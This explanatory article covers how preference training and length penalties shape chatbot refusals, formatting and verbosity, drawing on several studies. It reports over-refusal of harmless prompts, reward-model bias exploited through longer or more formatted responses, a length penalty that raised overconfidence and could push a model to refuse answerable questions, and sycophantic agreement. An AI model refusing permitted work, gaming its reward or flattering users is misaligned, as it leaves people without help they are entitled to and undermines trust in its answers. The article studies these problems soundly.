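Zhang and colleagues next used four reward models to train a Llama 3 chatbot with direct preference optimization. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the training pair. Bold text and lists became more common with every reward model, even the one trained without pairs biased toward formatting.

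A second experiment compared training on a single batch of responses with training in rounds, where the chatbot writes new responses after each update. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the chatbot's formatting was about as heavy as after training on 60,000 prompts in a single batch, and later rounds made it heavier. PPO, which also scores new responses during training, also had a stronger effect on formatting than the single batch.

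Repeated rounds of training could plausibly strengthen a habit. A single round can only favour the most heavily formatted responses that the original chatbot wrote. If that round makes lists common, the next can favour responses that have lists and even more formatting. Long refusals could become longer in the same way if the reward model scored longer ones higher.

### Safety data may favor short responses

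When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, longer responses tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.3 between length and score. Training a chatbot with that reward model did not make its responses longer. They point out that a short response, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

Formatting shows a similar reversal between chat and safety pairs. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, Zhang and colleagues found that only the preferred response contained a list in 3.69% of ordinary chat pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.64%. For safety pairs, the figures were 3.68% and 8.36%. Harmful instructions often come as numbered steps, which may explain the difference.

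Oprea and Bâra's length figures for HH-RLHF are less informative here because they appear to describe entire dialogues. None of these figures compares long refusals with short ones, and a preference for short responses overall could hide a preference for long refusals. Suppose a reward model scores three responses to a harmful prompt like this:

| Response | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 20 | 2.0 |
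| Long refusal | 60 | 2.5 |
| Harmful answer | 200 | 0 |

The correlation between length and score is −0.92, yet the longer refusal scores higher than the shorter one. If a chatbot initially gives each of the three responses a third of the time, its responses average 93 words. If training then made it always give the long refusal, that average would fall to 60 words, but the average length of its refusals would rise from 40 words to 60. A developer who checked only overall length would think the chatbot had become more concise.

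Singhal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did not vary the length of refusals alone in their experiments, so the claim that preference training makes refusals wordier is an inference. It relies on longer refusals having an advantage in Arena votes, which is uncertain, and on the finding that training magnified length and formatting in ordinary answers.

### When votes teach a model to answer

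The penalty for refusing in Arena votes is much larger than the effect of length, so training on such votes could make models refuse less often long before it changed how they word their refusals.

Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 14% of their Arena comparisons. If an answer beat a short refusal 86% of the time, its reward would be higher by log(86/14), or about 1.8. The long refusal's reward is again set 0.25 above the short one's, as in the earlier example. The chatbot starts out equally likely to give the answer, the short refusal or the long refusal, and λ is again the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

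| Reward | λ | Answer | Long refusal | Short refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 1 | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Votes only | 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Votes plus 3 points for refusing | 1 | 12% | 50% | 39% |
| Votes plus 3 points for refusing | 0.1 | almost 0% | 92% | 8% |

When the chatbot is trained on votes alone with weak restraint, it almost never refuses, so the wording of its refusals hardly matters. Adding a safety reward of 3 points makes it refuse instead, and then even the small preference for longer refusals has a large effect.

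The example simplifies a lot. Developers can train on more than Arena votes, and annotators who judge safety may strongly favor refusals of harmful requests. But wordy refusals are most likely to spread where one reward trains the model to refuse and another, based on general preferences, shapes how it refuses. On harmless prompts, where there is no good reason to add the 3 points, the pressure to answer is useful.

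### Written rules for refusals

Developers can reward specific features of a response so that votes don't decide its wording. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, lists propositions about a response, such as that it criticizes the user's values or states clearly that the model can't comply. The desired features depend on whether the right response is a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. For example, a message from someone asking how to kill themselves calls for a soft refusal.

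Under the rules, a hard refusal must state that the model can't comply. A soft refusal should ideally include both this statement and an apology. Threats and insults are unacceptable in both kinds of refusal, and mentioning the safety policy is undesirable even when the model complies. Separate propositions cover judgmental language and any content beyond a brief refusal.

Under rules like these, padding has no value. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" already contains an apology and a refusal. The 45-word refusal of the doctor's note would count as having more content because it also gives a reason and offers an email. A developer can then decide whether that content is welcome for a particular kind of request, instead of leaving the decision to a reward model's general preference for longer text.

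OpenAI compared three models: one trained with these rules, one trained on human safety data and one trained only to be helpful. In a published example on suicide, the first two began by telling the user they were sorry, so explicit rules need not produce cold refusals. But developers have to know what they want before they can write the rules. If nobody writes a rule about repetition, for example, a model could repeat itself without losing points.

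### Rewarding safety and helpfulness separately

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless prompts that look dangerous. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, worked on this problem with a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They argue that many safety-trained models settle on a response too early and use the reasoning only to confirm it.

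The unusual solution is to reward the model both for considering harmful interpretations in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. On harmful prompts, both rewards come from OpenAI's Moderation API. The reward for the reasoning rises with its harmfulness, up to a limit of 0.3, while the reward for the answer falls with its harmfulness. On harmless prompts, a reward model and an automated judge score how helpful the answer is. Including these prompts keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

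When Kim and Kumar added the two safety rewards and applied the total to the whole text, the reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. They then left out responses whose answers were already fully safe. This made the reasoning less harmful, but training was not stable until they applied each reward only to its own part of the text.

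They tested safety with two methods of attack on harmful prompts, and compliance with three sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. A combined score summarizes the two results:

| Training method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 |
| Both safety rewards applied to the whole text | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |

The model trained with separate rewards also did better than an earlier safety-trained model, which scored 0.909 and had more than four times as many parameters.

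The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared values. It slightly favors lopsided models. A model that is always safe but refuses every harmless prompt would score 0.71, compared with 0.50 under a simple average. Kim and Kumar also merged four training runs into one model for each method, so the scores don't show how much results vary between runs. The 0.02 improvement over the second method may therefore be less reliable than it seems.

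The safety reward measures only how harmful an answer is, so a one-line refusal and a carefully explained one should get nearly the same score. In one of the paper's examples, the model ends several sentences of reasoning with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." The evaluation counts how often models refuse, not how long or useful their refusals are. Training like this can correct a model's decisions about when to refuse without making its justified refusals more helpful to the user.

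### Length penalties and separate scores

Developers who do use general preferences can try to remove the reward for length. The simplest method is to subtract points for every token. Singhal and colleagues tried such a penalty, but training failed on two of their three datasets. On RLCD, the penalty reduced the average response from 94 tokens to 72, and the shorter responses won only 44% of comparisons with responses from ordinary PPO. A length bias in the automated judges may account for some of that loss.

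Length penalties also exist for direct preference optimization. R-DPO subtracts an amount proportional to length, while SimPO divides the implicit reward by length.

Zhang and colleagues tested a different approach, a reward model with two outputs that add up to the full score. Training pushes one output to follow the amount of formatting and the other to have no correlation with it. Developers can then discard the first output and use the second as a measure of quality. (The paper names the wrong output at this point, presumably by mistake.)

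The best version reduced the reward model's preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Its accuracy on safety pairs hardly changed, from 83.1% to 82.9%. Deleting every pair that contained formatting was equally effective at removing the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and reduced accuracy on safety pairs to 75.5%.

Applied to length, this method could, like other length corrections, reduce the credit that a refusal gets for giving a reason.

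### When one bias replaces another

Correcting for length can also change other features unintentionally. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama 3.2 chatbot with a length penalty and looked for side effects.

The prompts came from UltraFeedback and the scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four responses of up to 256 tokens, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more probable. The reward was

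reward = reward model's score − w × tokens / 100

When w is 8, a response loses 8 points if it is 100 tokens longer. Lamparth and colleagues set w to 0, 4 and 8 and trained four times at each setting. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Before training | w = 0 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
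| Accuracy, open questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned under pressure | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, by 17% between w = 0 and w = 8. Performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not fall. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, the chatbot's accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.25 to 0.41.

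Stated confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, showed no clear trend. The last row of the table measures this as how often the chatbot abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

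#### How much of this is overconfidence?

Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern "reward bias substitution". Training could no longer raise the reward by making responses longer, so it did so through another feature, in this case confidence. A length penalty discourages phrases that express doubt because they add words, and Fein and colleagues' tests had already shown that such phrases can lower a reward model's score.

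The chatbot's stated confidence rose only slightly, though. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest penalty. Higher confidence accounted for only 0.04 of that 0.19 increase, and lower accuracy accounted for the other 0.15.

The runs differed only in the penalty and random variation, so the penalty very probably caused the damage. At w = 0, both confidence and accuracy stayed close to their starting values. How the penalty caused the damage is less certain. A run with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help test the substitution account, which predicts that confidence would not rise in that case. The size of the damage is also uncertain. With four runs per setting, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at w = 8 extends from 0.29 to 0.52. At w = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were of borderline statistical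 significance.

#### Why ordinary checks can miss it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses. Even if its scores no longer follow length there, the model may still reward style in the new responses that training produces, because confidence or other features can vary far more in these than in the collection.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can fail however detailed it is. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same fixed collection of responses, but different starting chatbots. Every measurement on the collection agrees across the four cases, even measurements that use the true quality of each response. Yet training leads to four different outcomes:

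- Quality improves, and no other irrelevant feature changes.
- Quality improves, but another irrelevant feature changes too.
- Another irrelevant feature changes, and quality does not improve.
- Quality falls, although no other irrelevant feature changes.

To tell these apart, a developer has to measure quality and the other features in responses after training or selection with the corrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting chatbots. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show a clean success. Twelve found that quality improved after training or selection but did not report which other features changed.

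They also retested a published correction that adjusts scores using a curve fitted to length. Across all AlpacaEval responses, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newest reward models all favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The second result matters more because training uses comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

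#### What a length penalty could do to refusals

Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals, but their formula shows how a length penalty could affect them. If the short refusal of the doctor's note has 10 tokens and the long one has 55, then with w at 8 the long refusal loses 3.6 more points than the short one. Training will favour the short refusal unless the reward model adds more than 3.6 points for the explanation and the offer.

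The penalty is meant to stop wordy safety messages, but it could also make the chatbot refuse questions it should answer. A 200-token answer to a harmless question would lose 15.2 more points than the 10-token refusal, so the chatbot would learn to refuse unless the reward model scored the answer at least that much higher before the penalty.

Shorter responses can also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the post. A penalty on length might therefore encourage a chatbot to agree with someone instead of explaining why it won't help.

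A developer could count only the words outside a refusal's explanation and alternative, as in the analysis of votes, if a classifier can identify those parts reliably. The developer should measure how often the chatbot refuses harmless prompts, and how many of its refusals still give a reason or a usable alternative, before and after adding any penalty.
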